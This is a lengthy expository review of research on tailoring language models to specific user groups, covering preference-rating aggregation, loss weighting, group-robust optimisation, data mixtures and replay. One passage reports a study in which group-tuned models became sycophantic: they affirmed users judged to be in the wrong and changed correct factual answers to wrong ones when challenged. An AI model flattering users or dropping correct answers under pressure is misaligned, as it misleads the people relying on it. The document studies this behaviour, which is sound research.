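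A group that a model fits poorly can gain more from added data than a group it fits better. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reduced its Wasserstein distance from people with some high school but no diploma by 36%, from 0.260 to 0.168. For people with a bachelor's degree, the distance fell by 25%, from 0.234 to 0.175, so the fine-tuned model fit the less educated group slightly better.

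### The same amount of data from each group

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five replies to prompts about gender, scoring each on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The replies came from an uncensored model, so some were offensive.

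The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. The two groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings. The table gives the difference between the two groups' models, averaged across seven starting models. GPT-4o-mini scored each reply for toxicity from 0 to 1 and classified it as emotionally aware or not.

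| Models compared | Quality | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on liberals' ratings, minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| Trained on White participants' ratings, minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Trained on women's ratings, minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |

The first figure means that about five more replies in every hundred counted as emotionally aware. Each pair of groups supplied equal amounts of data, so the differences must come from the content of the ratings rather than their share or number. In the full sample, White participants outnumbered Black participants by 748 to 138, so a model trained on everyone's ratings would combine the effects of content and share.

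Men rated the same pool of replies as less toxic than women did, while conservatives and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals and White participants did. Ratings from people who find fewer faults may change the model less, which would explain the direction of all three differences.

But the results don't show which group got the model it wanted, because participants didn't rate the finished models and GPT-4o-mini applied one standard to all of them. If that standard is closer to White liberals' idea of emotional awareness, models trained on other people's ratings would score lower even if they suited those people perfectly.

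### Keeping raters' disagreement

Raters disagreed on 85% of the replies, so Ali and colleagues also tested different ways of combining the toxicity ratings. The table shows how much each method reduced the trained models' toxicity.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating of each reply | −0.229 |
| The most common rating of each reply | −0.158 |
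| One rater's judgement of each reply | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did (0.242 / 0.158 = 1.53). It also provided about three times as many training ratings, but that probably isn't the main reason for the larger reduction. Averaging worked almost as well, even though it leaves only one rating per reply, as majority voting does.

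An average preserves some of a minority's objection. If two raters strongly disagree that a reply is toxic and a third strongly agrees, the majority rating is 1 out of 5, but the average is 2.3. Majority voting also works badly with only about three raters per reply. Two raters who disagree always produce a tie, which the researchers broke at random. This may be why majority voting did little better than picking one rater's judgement. The result for unanimous ratings is hard to interpret because only about 260 of the 1,761 replies had them.

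Toxicity also fell more with a finer rating scale, by 0.242 with five points compared with 0.198 when the researchers reduced the ratings to agree or disagree.

These results are a good reason to keep individual ratings, at least when a developer wants less toxic replies. They don't show that the dissenting raters were better served. A single model trained on all the ratings still averages conflicting preferences, as the reward models did.

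### When an average hides a small group

In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) examined how well models fit groups whose data was already part of a larger mix. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on PRISM and on Community Alignment, another large collection of people's preferences between replies. For each comparison, they measured the margin, the log probability the model gives the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one. Education groups that supplied few comparisons tended to have smaller margins.

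The usual average hides a small group's low margin because it counts every comparison equally. Suppose graduates supply 900 comparisons with an average margin of 1.0, and people without a high-school diploma supply 100 with an average margin of 0.2. The average over comparisons (the micro average) is 0.92, while the average over groups (the macro average) is 0.60. The macro average reflects the smaller group's low margin more strongly, but it would also be 0.60 if both groups averaged 0.60.

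Imai and colleagues' remedy doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. Standard direct preference optimisation also uses the Bradley-Terry model, so the probability that a person prefers the chosen reply is

σ(βΔr) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔr)),

where Δr is how much more the training has favoured the chosen reply than the rejected one. The penalty strength β also sets how sharply people are assumed to distinguish between replies. It is normally the same for every comparison. MixDPO instead learns a distribution of values for β and minimises

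−log(the average of σ(βΔr) over that distribution).

The aim is to let some preferences count as strong and others as weak. Suppose β is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, and a person's choice contradicts the model's current ranking by Δr = −20. The slope of the loss, which determines how much the comparison changes the model, is then 0.022, compared with 0.088 if β were fixed at 0.1.

This makes sense if the person was nearly indifferent or made a mistake. But a minority that firmly wants the opposite of the majority also makes choices that contradict the model's ranking, so the method could reduce that minority's influence. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model differences in how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not differences in what people consider good.

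On PRISM, the method increased the margins of all the demographic groups for Pythia-2.8B, another small open model, but a larger margin doesn't necessarily mean that the model ranks more of a group's comparisons correctly. With one type of distribution for β, the overall win rate rose from 51.1% to 62.3% in the main results, but from 58.7% to 64.0% in the appendix for the same settings. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the version with this distribution lowered the win rate from 69.3% to 58.2%.

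### Equal training but unequal gains

In the most direct test of who gains, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, August 2026) adapted four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to 13 US groups, defined by politics, sex, education, income or marital status. They turned opinion-poll questions into messages a user might send to an assistant, and a language model wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. In every training pair, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply for another.

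Groups in the same category, such as Democrats and Republicans, had equal numbers of training pairs on the same questions. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies and, separately, stating the user's group in the prompt of an untrained model. They then counted how often each model favoured the group's most common answer on about 265 new questions. The table shows averages over the four models.

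| Group | Original models | Group named in the prompt | After preference tuning, group not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5% | 41.6% | 53.4% |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 38.2% | 41.7% |
| Women | 39.0% | 39.8% | 48.2% |
| Men | 40.8% | 41.0% | 43.6% |
| Never married | 40.3% | 41.9% | 49.1% |
| Married or living with a partner | 40.0% | 40.7% | 44.9% |

Preference tuning improved the fit for all 13 groups, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened in every category. The gap between political groups roughly doubled, from 5.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Men started slightly ahead of women, but women gained about three times as much and ended ahead. The differences in gains were statistically clear for politics, sex and marital status, but not for education or income. Each model had only one training run per group, so these tests don't account for variation between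 runs.

The average over all 13 groups rose from 39.8% to 47.1%, with gains ranging from 2.8 points for men to 12.9 for Democrats. Naming the group had much less effect than training, but it narrowed the political gap by helping Republicans more than Democrats.

Unequal amounts of data can't explain these results. One possible cause is that the models already leaned left. Graham and colleagues gave the same explanation for why their left-leaning economics answers withstood dilution better. But a left lean doesn't explain why women overtook men. Groups may also differ in how much their members agree. Zhao and colleagues propose training on randomly formed groups to help separate these causes.

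The gains went mainly to the intended group. On questions where two groups' most common answers differed, the original models chose a given group's answer 29.1% of the time, compared with 40.6% for models tuned for that group and 28.0% for models tuned for another group in the same category. *Population Fidelity* (2026) found no advantage for the intended group in a test on countries. Fine-tuning for Germany improved the match with Germans in 18 of 48 comparisons (37.5%) and the match with people in other countries in 38.0% of comparisons.

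Zhao and colleagues also tested for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or honest judgement. Preference tuning didn't make the models uniformly more sycophantic. When users described conflicts in which other people had judged them to be in the wrong, models tuned for Democrats affirmed them about 0.3 points more on a five-point scale than models tuned for Republicans did. But when users challenged answers to factual questions, the models tuned for Democrats changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 10% of cases, compared with 13% for those tuned for Republicans.

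The factual questions contained no information about the user's group, so training on one group's opinions can change how a model treats everyone. Some of the difference in sympathy may come from the opinions themselves. A model that has learned a group's views on work and family might side with a user because the user's position matches those views, not because of a tendency to please users.

### Testing with and without the group named

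Naming the group in the prompt can make the fit worse, although it is an obvious remedy when users give no cue. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, asked 23 open models to rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, then compared the spread of each model's ratings with that of real groups' ratings.

When no group was named, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, models with only pretraining scored an average of 0.089 higher with White raters than with Black raters. The average gap was 0.047 for models that had also been trained to follow instructions. A gap of 0.089 is equivalent to moving more than a third of a model's ratings by one step on a five-point scale.

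Naming the group had little effect on the instruction-following models on average, because their ratings moved closer to those of majority groups but further from those of minorities. This divergence was strongest for offensiveness, where naming two characteristics made it worse. Models with only pretraining didn't show this pattern, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning causes it.

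Comparing average ratings can also miss a poor match between a model's predictions and the range of ratings within a group. In one example, four men gave a comment two ratings of 2 and two of 3, while four women gave it two 1s, a 3 and a 5. Both groups averaged 2.5, but only the women included someone who found the comment very offensive. When told to answer as a woman, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model assigned 84% probability to the lowest rating.

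An evaluation of a model trained on a group's data should report the fit for each group before and after training, and the number of people each figure is based on. It should also include the fit of models trained on other groups' data, to show whether the gain is specific to the target group. For small groups, comparing two random halves of the human answers would show how much of the distance between the model's answers and the human answers could be sampling noise.

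Both the original models and those trained on a group's data need to be tested with and without the group named. Zhao and colleagues named the group only when testing the original models, so their study doesn't show whether naming it would help or harm a trained model.

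## Whether weighting can make up for scarce data

A developer who can't collect more target data can still give each target example more weight in training. In one simple case, we can calculate the best weighting exactly, and it sometimes favours the generic data.

### The best weight for an average

Suppose a developer wants to know the average score that target users would give a reply. There are n scores from target users, which vary around the true average with a variance of 1, and an unlimited supply of generic scores whose average is off by δ. The developer's estimate gives the target average a weight of w and the generic average a weight of 1 − w. Its expected squared error is

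error = w²/n + (1 − w)²δ².

The first term is the noise of a small sample, and the second is the bias of the generic source. Their sum is lowest when w/n = (1 − w)δ², which gives

w = n / (n + 1/δ²) and error = 1 / (n + 1/δ²).

The whole generic source is therefore worth 1/δ² target scores, or 25 if δ = 0.2.

| Target scores | Best weight on target data | Error at the best weight | Error with target data only | Error with plain pooling |
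|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.029 | 0.100 | 0.040 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.00098 | 0.00100 | 0.040 |

With fewer than 25 target scores, the generic data should get most of the weight. A developer who has ten scores and ignores the generic data gets an error 3.5 times as large as necessary. In this example w is also the degree of tracking, so the best estimate for target users has a degree of only 0.29. Closer tracking would mostly reproduce chance variation in the small sample.

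Plain pooling fails because an unlimited generic source outweighs any number of target scores. With m generic scores, the best weighting counts each target score 1 + mδ² times as heavily as a generic one, however many target scores there are. That is 41 times for a thousand generic scores and about 40,000 times for a million. Generic scores beyond the first thousand add little, since a thousand are already worth 24.4 target scores and no number is worth more than 25.

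The best weight also differs between questions. In the earlier reward-model example, target users preferred answer A 90% of the time and generic annotators 30%. A single target verdict has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the squared difference between the groups is 0.36, so all the generic verdicts together are worth a quarter of one target verdict. If generic annotators preferred A 85% of the time, their verdicts together would be worth 36 target verdicts. A single weight for a whole dataset is therefore a compromise between questions on which the groups agree and questions on which they disagree.

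### From averages to trained models

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, extended this calculation to trained models. Their "surrogate" data corresponds to generic data here. They average the loss within each source, then give the target average a weight of w and the surrogate average a weight of 1 − w. They propose that the model's error on target data, above the lowest error possible, is roughly

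excess error = (1 − w)²B + [(1 − w)²G^(1/β) + w²T^(1/β)]^β.

Here T is the excess error of a model trained on the target data alone, and B is the excess error of one trained on unlimited generic data. G is the additional error from having limited generic data, and β describes how fast errors fall as the amount of data grows. With β = 1, the law has the same form as the error of the weighted average. A developer can estimate all four quantities from models trained on one source at a time, then calculate the best weight before training on any mixture.

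Jain and colleagues tested the law on several pairs of sources. They predicted the sentiment of IMDB film reviews using additional reviews from Rotten Tomatoes or of books, and the progress of cancer in 3,580 women using additional data on 3,640 men. They also classified photographs into ten categories using a second collection that shared no images or categories with the first. The law predicted the error well in most combinations. In the film-review test, a well-weighted mixture beat either source alone, whereas pooling the data without weights could give worse results as the amount of generic data grew.

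Surprisingly, even unrelated photographs can help. Jain and colleagues attribute this to Stein's paradox, a result from statistics about estimating three or more numbers at once. Pulling all the estimates slightly towards an arbitrary point lowers their total expected error, because the pull removes more noise than it adds bias. In the averaging problem with d numbers, an unlimited generic source at a total squared distance R is worth d/R target examples. If R is 2, that is half an example when d is 1 and 250 examples when d is 500.

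This result is of limited use to a developer. The paradox concerns total error, and the same pull can make particular estimates worse, especially those on which target users differ most from everyone else. The developer also has to find the right weight without knowing how much the sources differ. Jain and colleagues recommend testing several weights on held-out target data, and they set aside 10,000 IMDB reviews for this. That is twice as many examples as the developer with 5,000 conversations has in total. Their text models were also tiny, with at most one hidden layer of 32 units.

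### Why the effect of weights can fade

The main objection is that the weights may eventually stop affecting a large network's behaviour. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The weights strongly affected the classifiers early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to how often a classifier predicted "dog".

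A small example shows why. Put a target example at +1 on a line and a generic example at −1, and let a classifier separate them at a boundary b. Its score for a point x is c(x − b), where c measures its confidence. Once both examples are on the correct side, the loss on each is roughly e to the power of minus its score in the correct direction. If the target example has a weight of k, the total loss is

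k × e^(−c(1 − b)) + e^(−c(1 + b)),

which is lowest at b = −ln k / (2c). A weight of 256 moves the boundary by 0.55 when c = 5, but by only 0.055 when c = 50. Training can always lower the loss further by raising c, so the boundary drifts back to the midpoint whatever the weight.

The effect of weighting fades because the network can fit every training example. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels, the weights still made little difference, because the network could memorise the wrong labels too.

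One option is to stop c from growing. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, didn't, because it doesn't penalise large parameters. Byrd and Lipton found the L2 remedy unsatisfying because a group's influence then depends on a penalty that developers set for other reasons.

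Another remedy is to put the factor inside the exponent, where it still has an effect as c grows. *Importance Tempering* (Lu, Izzo and colleagues, 2022) multiplies each example's score by a factor f for its group. In the small example, a factor of 0.5 for the target example moves the boundary towards −1/3 as c grows, instead of back to 0. The paper recommends, on theoretical grounds, a factor proportional to the square root of the group's size. On a ten-category image set in which five categories had a hundredth as many pictures as the others, accuracy in the worst category rose from 21.5% to 57.2%.

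That result came from applying the factor to the classifier's final layer, which is possible only if the groups are the categories themselves. For groups of users, the factor must be applied to the features that feed into that layer, and this version raised the worst category's accuracy to only 25.9%. Direct preference optimisation has an obvious place for such a factor, because its loss already multiplies the margin by β, but Lu and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

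Developers can also subsample, discarding generic examples until the sources are equal in size. Byrd and Lipton found that subsampling changed a network's predictions even when weights didn't. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, proved that subsampling helps the minority group in a simplified network with more parameters than training examples. When there are fewer parameters than examples, they prefer weighting because it uses all the data. The developer with 5,000 target conversations and a million generic ones would have to discard 99.5% of the generic data to make the sources equal.

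Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied a case between these extremes, in which developers retrain only a model's last layer. If κ is the number of trained parameters per example and π is the minority's share, the weight that gives both groups equal error is

(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) × κ / (2π − κ).

The first term is the usual rule, which weights each group by the inverse of its size. With a 20% minority and one parameter for every five examples, that rule gives the minority a weight of 4, but the full formula gives 7. In one of the paper's examples, the minority's error, calculated from the paper's equations, is 9.4% with no correction, 9.1% after subsampling and 5.5% with a weight of 7.

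The formula works only if κ is less than 2π, meaning that there are more than half as many minority examples as trained parameters. A last layer with 4,096 inputs would need about 2,050 minority examples. The theory covers simple two-way classification, so it doesn't carry over directly to a language model, but it suggests that weighting has less effect when the target sample is small relative to the number of parameters being trained.

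### Language models trained for a few passes

Developers stop training most language models long before the effect of weighting would fade. They usually fine-tune BERT, an early language model, for three or four passes over the data. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned it to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain how weights affect learning early in training. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with ten. Without weights, the network told the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model, both kinds of training end at the same solution, and the weights only change the order in which the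 network learns, which matters a lot if a developer stops training early.

Language data is also hard to fit perfectly, and weights lose their effect when the fit is perfect. Many continuations of a sentence are reasonable, and two groups can give opposite verdicts on the same pair of replies, so the weights keep affecting the model however long it trains. In the reward-model example, where target data made up 5% of the comparisons, giving each target verdict a weight of ten raises the predicted preference for A from 0.33 to 0.51, and further training doesn't undo that.

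In preference tuning, a weight's effect is more likely to fade when each prompt appears only once, because a large model can memorise every verdict. *TPO* (2026) contrasts its own robust loss with standard direct preference optimisation, in which the margins between chosen and rejected replies can grow without limit, much as c does in the small example. In practice, models often stop well short of fitting everyone's preferences, which leaves errors that a weight can still correct. In *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), the margins of two small models rose for majority preferences but stayed negative and got worse for minority preferences.

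Fine-tuning experiments also show that loss weights change the result, though not always for the better. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) found that weighting whole examples worked much better than weighting individual tokens for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Weighting tokens made it hard for the model to learn the mathematics it was being trained on. In *Filter-then-Weight* (2026), an automatic weighting step made fine-tuning worse until the method accounted for how the optimiser rescales each update.

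Very large weights also create a practical problem, because weighting makes the size of updates vary more from batch to batch than upsampling does. Li and colleagues measured a variance of 2.25 with weighting and 0.62 with equivalent upsampling. Both methods eventually reached the same loss, but a developer who needs a weight in the thousands would do better to draw target examples more often, up to the point where repetition starts to hurt.

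### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Fixed weights require the developer to know in advance which group needs help. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adjust the weights during training instead. Like the max-min remedy, their method aims to do as well as possible for the worst-served group, but it needs no separate reward models. It adds the user's group to every prompt, keeps a weight for each group, and repeats these steps:

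1. Draw a comparison at random from the whole dataset, so that larger groups come up more often.
2. Calculate the model's loss on it and divide by the group's share of the data, which makes up for how rarely small groups come up.
3. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × the result), where η is a small constant.
4. Rescale the weights of all the groups so that they sum to 1.
5. Update the model on the comparison, in proportion to the group's new weight divided by its share of the data.

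Suppose two groups each start with a weight of 0.5, η is 0.01, and the model's average loss is 0.9 for target users and 0.4 for generic users. If those losses stayed the same for 100 steps, the target group's weight would rise to about 0.62. In practice, the target group's loss should fall as its weight grows, and the weights stop changing once the losses are equal.

Ramesh and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with two groups. When the groups differed only in size, the method did somewhat better than weighting each group by the inverse of its size. When they were equally large but one was harder to learn, weighting by size changed nothing, while the new method still reduced the worst group's error. The advantage was largest when the groups differed in both size and difficulty.

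They then trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on opinion-poll answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred reply was each country's most common answer, and the rejected reply was another answer picked at random. For this test they used a squared loss, which trains the model toward a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. Compared with the same training without group weights, the method improved the worst group's loss and accuracy and narrowed the gap between groups.

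The two groups that gained weight were apparently Egypt and Japan, going by the order in which the paper lists the countries. Japan had the most data of the five, with 712 questions, and China had the least, with 309. Giving smaller groups more weight would therefore have favoured China, which the model already fit fairly well, over the countries it fit less well.

The method offers little when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn, and Ramesh and colleagues warn that protecting the worst-served group can lower average performance. A high loss may also mean that a group's members disagree. If a group splits evenly on every question, no model can get its average loss on that group below 0.69, compared with 0.33 for a group that splits 90 to 10. The evenly split group would keep gaining weight even after the model had learned all it could from that group's answers. *STaR-DRO* (2026)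 notes that preference datasets usually contain few observations per group, so spreading weight across all the groups can amplify noise.

None of these experiments mixed a small target sample with a large generic one. Every prompt also named the group, so the results don't show what happens to users who give no cue.

### Letting an optimiser choose the mixture

Other methods choose each source's share of the fine-tuning data automatically. In *Data Mixing Optimization*, Li and colleagues predict a model's loss on each kind of data as

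loss = C × (N + k × M^a)^(−b) + E,

where N is the number of training tokens of that kind, M is the number of all other tokens, and the remaining letters are constants that they fit from short training runs. The term k × M^a converts the other data into an equivalent amount of the right kind. They then search for the shares that give the lowest total loss for the full training budget.

With instructions, mathematics and code as the three kinds of data, the mixture chosen by the search gave a loss on each kind that was on average only 0.66% above the best found by trying many mixtures. The best shares changed with the amount of data, as they did in pretraining. The constants for Llama 3.2 3B, taken in tokens as the paper defines them, imply that 1.32 million tokens of mathematics and code were worth only about 340 tokens of instructions. If that is right, a developer with few target conversations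 can't expect much help from other kinds of fine-tuning data. The law also treats every token as new, so a developer can't use it to tell when a larger share would mean too much repetition.

*DomainPilot* (Zhang, 2026) sets the mixture according to how the loss on each kind of data falls during training. Kinds of data with a high final loss, slow progress and room to improve get a larger share. For Qwen3-1.7B, this meant 25% more data on using tools and 15% more on software engineering, but 8% less chat. Scores on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and tool use rose by 1.8 to 3.8 points with no extra data.

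The evidence for the method itself is weak. Zhang tested one small model and has only planned the second stage, which would account for how different kinds of data affect each other. The method uses the "learning speed" of each fitted loss curve to set the shares, but for four of the five published loss curves the fitted curve is practically flat, so its learning speed has no real meaning.

The cut in chat data is more worrying for anyone who cares about a model's manners. The method cut chat data because it had the lowest final loss and the fastest progress, but none of the four tests measured how the model talks to people. The method would also cut data on formal address, since a model can learn that quickly too.

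A small target sample can also guide the choice of generic data. *DataFlex* (2026) describes ADAPT, a method that weights each training example by how closely it resembles a small reference set. A developer could use the 5,000 formal conversations as that set and give more weight to the generic conversations most like them. In the averaging problem, this reduces δ, which makes the generic data more useful. But similarity in subject could easily outweigh similarity in manner, in which case the weights would favour conversations about passports even if they were chatty.

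### Multiplying the target data with a stronger model

A developer can have a stronger model write more target examples instead of weighting the existing ones. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested this in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They had human preferences for summaries of Reddit posts but wanted a model that summarised news, so they had a larger model write new summaries of the news articles and used these as training answers.

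The table shows how often a judge, GPT-5-nano, preferred a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B model's news summaries to the human-written ones.

| Fine-tuning data | Win rate on news |
|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 36.1% |
| Original news summaries | 54.9% |
| Reddit and original news summaries | 57.3% |
| Synthetic Reddit summaries | 44.2% |
| Synthetic news summaries | 83.4% |

The stronger model's Reddit summaries added just 8 points, so its writing explains only part of the gain. A tenth of the synthetic news data gave a win rate of 83.7%, which fits the view that a small targeted sample can be enough when the model already has the skill.

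But the summaries became much more alike. On a measure of how much the meaning varies between several summaries of the same article, a model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries scored 0.46. Models given synthetic news data scored 0.07 or 0.08 with methods that train on a fixed dataset, and 0.22 to 0.25 with methods in which the model learns from its own attempts. About 10% of one model's summaries followed the same template, opening with "The article discusses" and then describing what the author argues. The template was almost as common in the stronger model's own summaries, but appeared in only about 0.2% of the human ones.

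This happened partly because the new preferences didn't come from any target population. In each synthetic comparison, Karouzos and colleagues marked the stronger model's summary as better and the original human summary as worse, so the method trained models away from the only human writing available for the target. Readers of news summaries may not mind. But a developer who expanded 5,000 volunteers' conversations this way would get a much larger set of formal replies in the stronger model's formal style.

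### Missing information and the choice of whom to count

Weighting can only change how much a model learns from the examples it has. In the averaging problem, the lowest possible error with ten target scores is 0.029. Reaching 0.008 takes 90 more target scores or a generic source closer to the target users. If nobody over 70 volunteered a conversation, no weighting of the 5,000 conversations can teach the model what older people want.

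An early speech recognition experiment shows the difference between changing a model's default and teaching it something new. *Large-Scale Multilingual Speech Recognition with a Streaming End-to-End Model* (2019) upsampled Indian languages with few recordings. This helped when the model had to infer the language, because it became less likely to default to the most common one. When the model received the language as an input, the benefit disappeared entirely. The translation model from the same year did gain from upsampling even though a marker identified the language, perhaps because it hadn't yet learned all it could from the smallest languages' data.

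The formula for the best weight also assumes that only the target users matter. If the assistant serves generic users as well, the developer has to decide how much each group counts. In the reward-model example, target users are 5% of the total. Counting every person equally gives a predicted preference for A of 0.33, and counting the two groups equally gives 0.60. Minimising the loss of the worse-served group, as Group Robust Preference Optimization does, gives 0.50.

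Each rule is defensible, but they give different answers from the same verdicts. Ali and colleagues similarly note that every way of combining ratings from raters who disagree builds in its own assumption about how to handle the disagreement. More data would make all three figures more precise but wouldn't show which one the developer should use.

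## When in training the target data is shown

The target data's share of a training run is the same whether the model sees that data first, last or throughout. The order still matters, because each update starts from the weights that earlier updates produced.

A rough calculation shows how much the timing matters. Suppose the model starts out behaving like the generic data, and each training example moves its behaviour 0.1% of the way towards the behaviour that example shows. Training uses 1,000 target examples and 9,000 generic ones that show the opposite behaviour, so the target data's share is 10% in every row.

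| When the target examples come | Degree of tracking at the end |
|---|---|
| All at the start | below 0.0001 |
| Spread evenly over the run | 0.10 |
| Spread over the last 2,000 examples, half of them generic | 0.43 |
| All at the end | 0.63 |

The 80 texts that changed GPT-3 came after all the generic text, so they had the advantage shown in the bottom row. The calculation also predicts that generic data in the final stage weakens the effect of the target data, and that target data shown early has almost no lasting effect. Experiments contradict both predictions, at least when the sources don't train opposite behaviour.

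### Fine-tuning sets most stances, but later training can change them

Preference tuning usually follows supervised fine-tuning, so the calculation suggests that it should determine a model's final values. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that it often doesn't. They took 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, from the PRISM conversations. They saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models (3 to 8 billion parameters) throughout training and had each copy answer every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to be supportive, neutral or opposed.

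Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances early and sharply. The WildChat dataset contains real users' conversations with an older OpenAI model that often gave neutral answers. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on it raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and most of that change came in the first 9% of the training steps. With Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, while that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not views on immigration.

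Preference tuning on a standard dataset had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues tried three algorithms, which raised the probability of a supportive answer on abortion, immigration and climate change by between 0.01 and 0.27. They call these changes minimal, which understates the effect on climate change, where two of the algorithms raised that probability by at least 0.20.

They suspected the preference data was the reason, because the preferred and rejected replies in such datasets usually take the same stance and differ mainly in style. To test this, they had a larger model write a supportive and an opposed reply to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive replies as preferred, direct preference optimisation raised the small Llama's support on immigration by 0.53. SimPO, a variant that doesn't compare the model with its starting point, raised it by 0.15. Reinforcement learning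 with a reward model didn't change it, apparently because of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A weaker penalty allowed larger shifts.

A later stage can therefore override an earlier one if its data contrasts replies that differ in the relevant behaviour and its algorithm lets the model change enough. Formal address learned in fine-tuning should mostly survive preference tuning on pairs of equally formal replies, but may not survive tuning on pairs that consistently favour the chattier reply. Bhatia and colleagues always ran supervised fine-tuning first, so they can't tell whether its large effect comes from running first or from how it trains the model.

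### Generic data can make target data go further

Developers normally use replay to stop a model from forgetting its general abilities while it learns from target data. Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that replay can also help the model learn the target data itself.

They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens in two stages, with only 4 million distinct target tokens. Stage 1 used only web text, and all the target data appeared in Stage 2. The replay fraction, ρ, is the fraction of Stage 2 steps that use web text. As they raised ρ, they shortened Stage 1 to keep the total number of steps constant.

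Suppose the target data fills 40 of 1,000 steps. Without replay, the model trains on web text for 960 steps and then on target data for 40. With ρ = 0.5, it trains on web text for 920 steps and then on an even mix for 80. Both runs contain 40 steps of target data and 960 of web text, so the share, number and repetition of the target examples are the same, and only the position of some web text differs.

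Kotha and Liang measured the benefit of replay by how much more target data ordinary fine-tuning would need to reach the same loss on unseen target text. To match the best replay fraction, ordinary fine-tuning would need 1.87 times as much target data for instruction following, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code. For instruction following, that means about 7.5 million tokens instead of 4 million.

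The best replay fraction was above zero, so the two sources don't only compete. Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons why replay helps. It slightly reduces an instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and it may keep the model from fitting the noise in a small sample. The second reason resembles the explanation for why models could train on the same German text so many times when it was mixed with fresh English text.

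But these sources, like the German and English text, barely conflict, so the results don't show that replaying chatty conversations would make an assistant more formal.

The size of each update matters as well as the order. Developers usually lower the learning rate almost to zero by the end of pretraining, then raise it again for fine-tuning. Kotha and Liang also tried one continuous schedule, holding the rate steady until the last 10% of training and then lowering it. Ordinary fine-tuning would need between 2.77 times (instructions) and 9.92 times (code) as much target data to match the results. The last two columns below show further gains over this schedule.

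| Target data | Replay in ordinary fine-tuning | Replay with one continuous schedule | Replay and some target data in Stage 1, with one continuous schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Code | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

Replay mattered less when the model had already seen target data in Stage 1. With three-quarters of the code there, it no longer helped.

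Most developers can change only the fine-tuning stage, so Kotha and Liang also tested replay on existing 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Replay improved accuracy by up to 4.5% on a web-browsing task and by up to 2% on questions in Basque. But a replay fraction of ρ requires 1/(1 − ρ) times as many fine-tuning steps.

Preventing forgetting takes very little generic data. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text. They found that a mix with just 1% pretraining data largely prevented forgetting. In one run, this amounted to about 600,000 generic tokens. They predict the loss on generic text after fine-tuning as

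L = L₀ + A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E,

where L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, D is the number of distinct target tokens, N is the number of parameters and p is the replay fraction. The other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text. With the published constants, replaying 1% removes between 51% (for Wikipedia) and 96% (for mathematics problems) of the middle term, which is the part of the forgetting that depends on the model and the sample.

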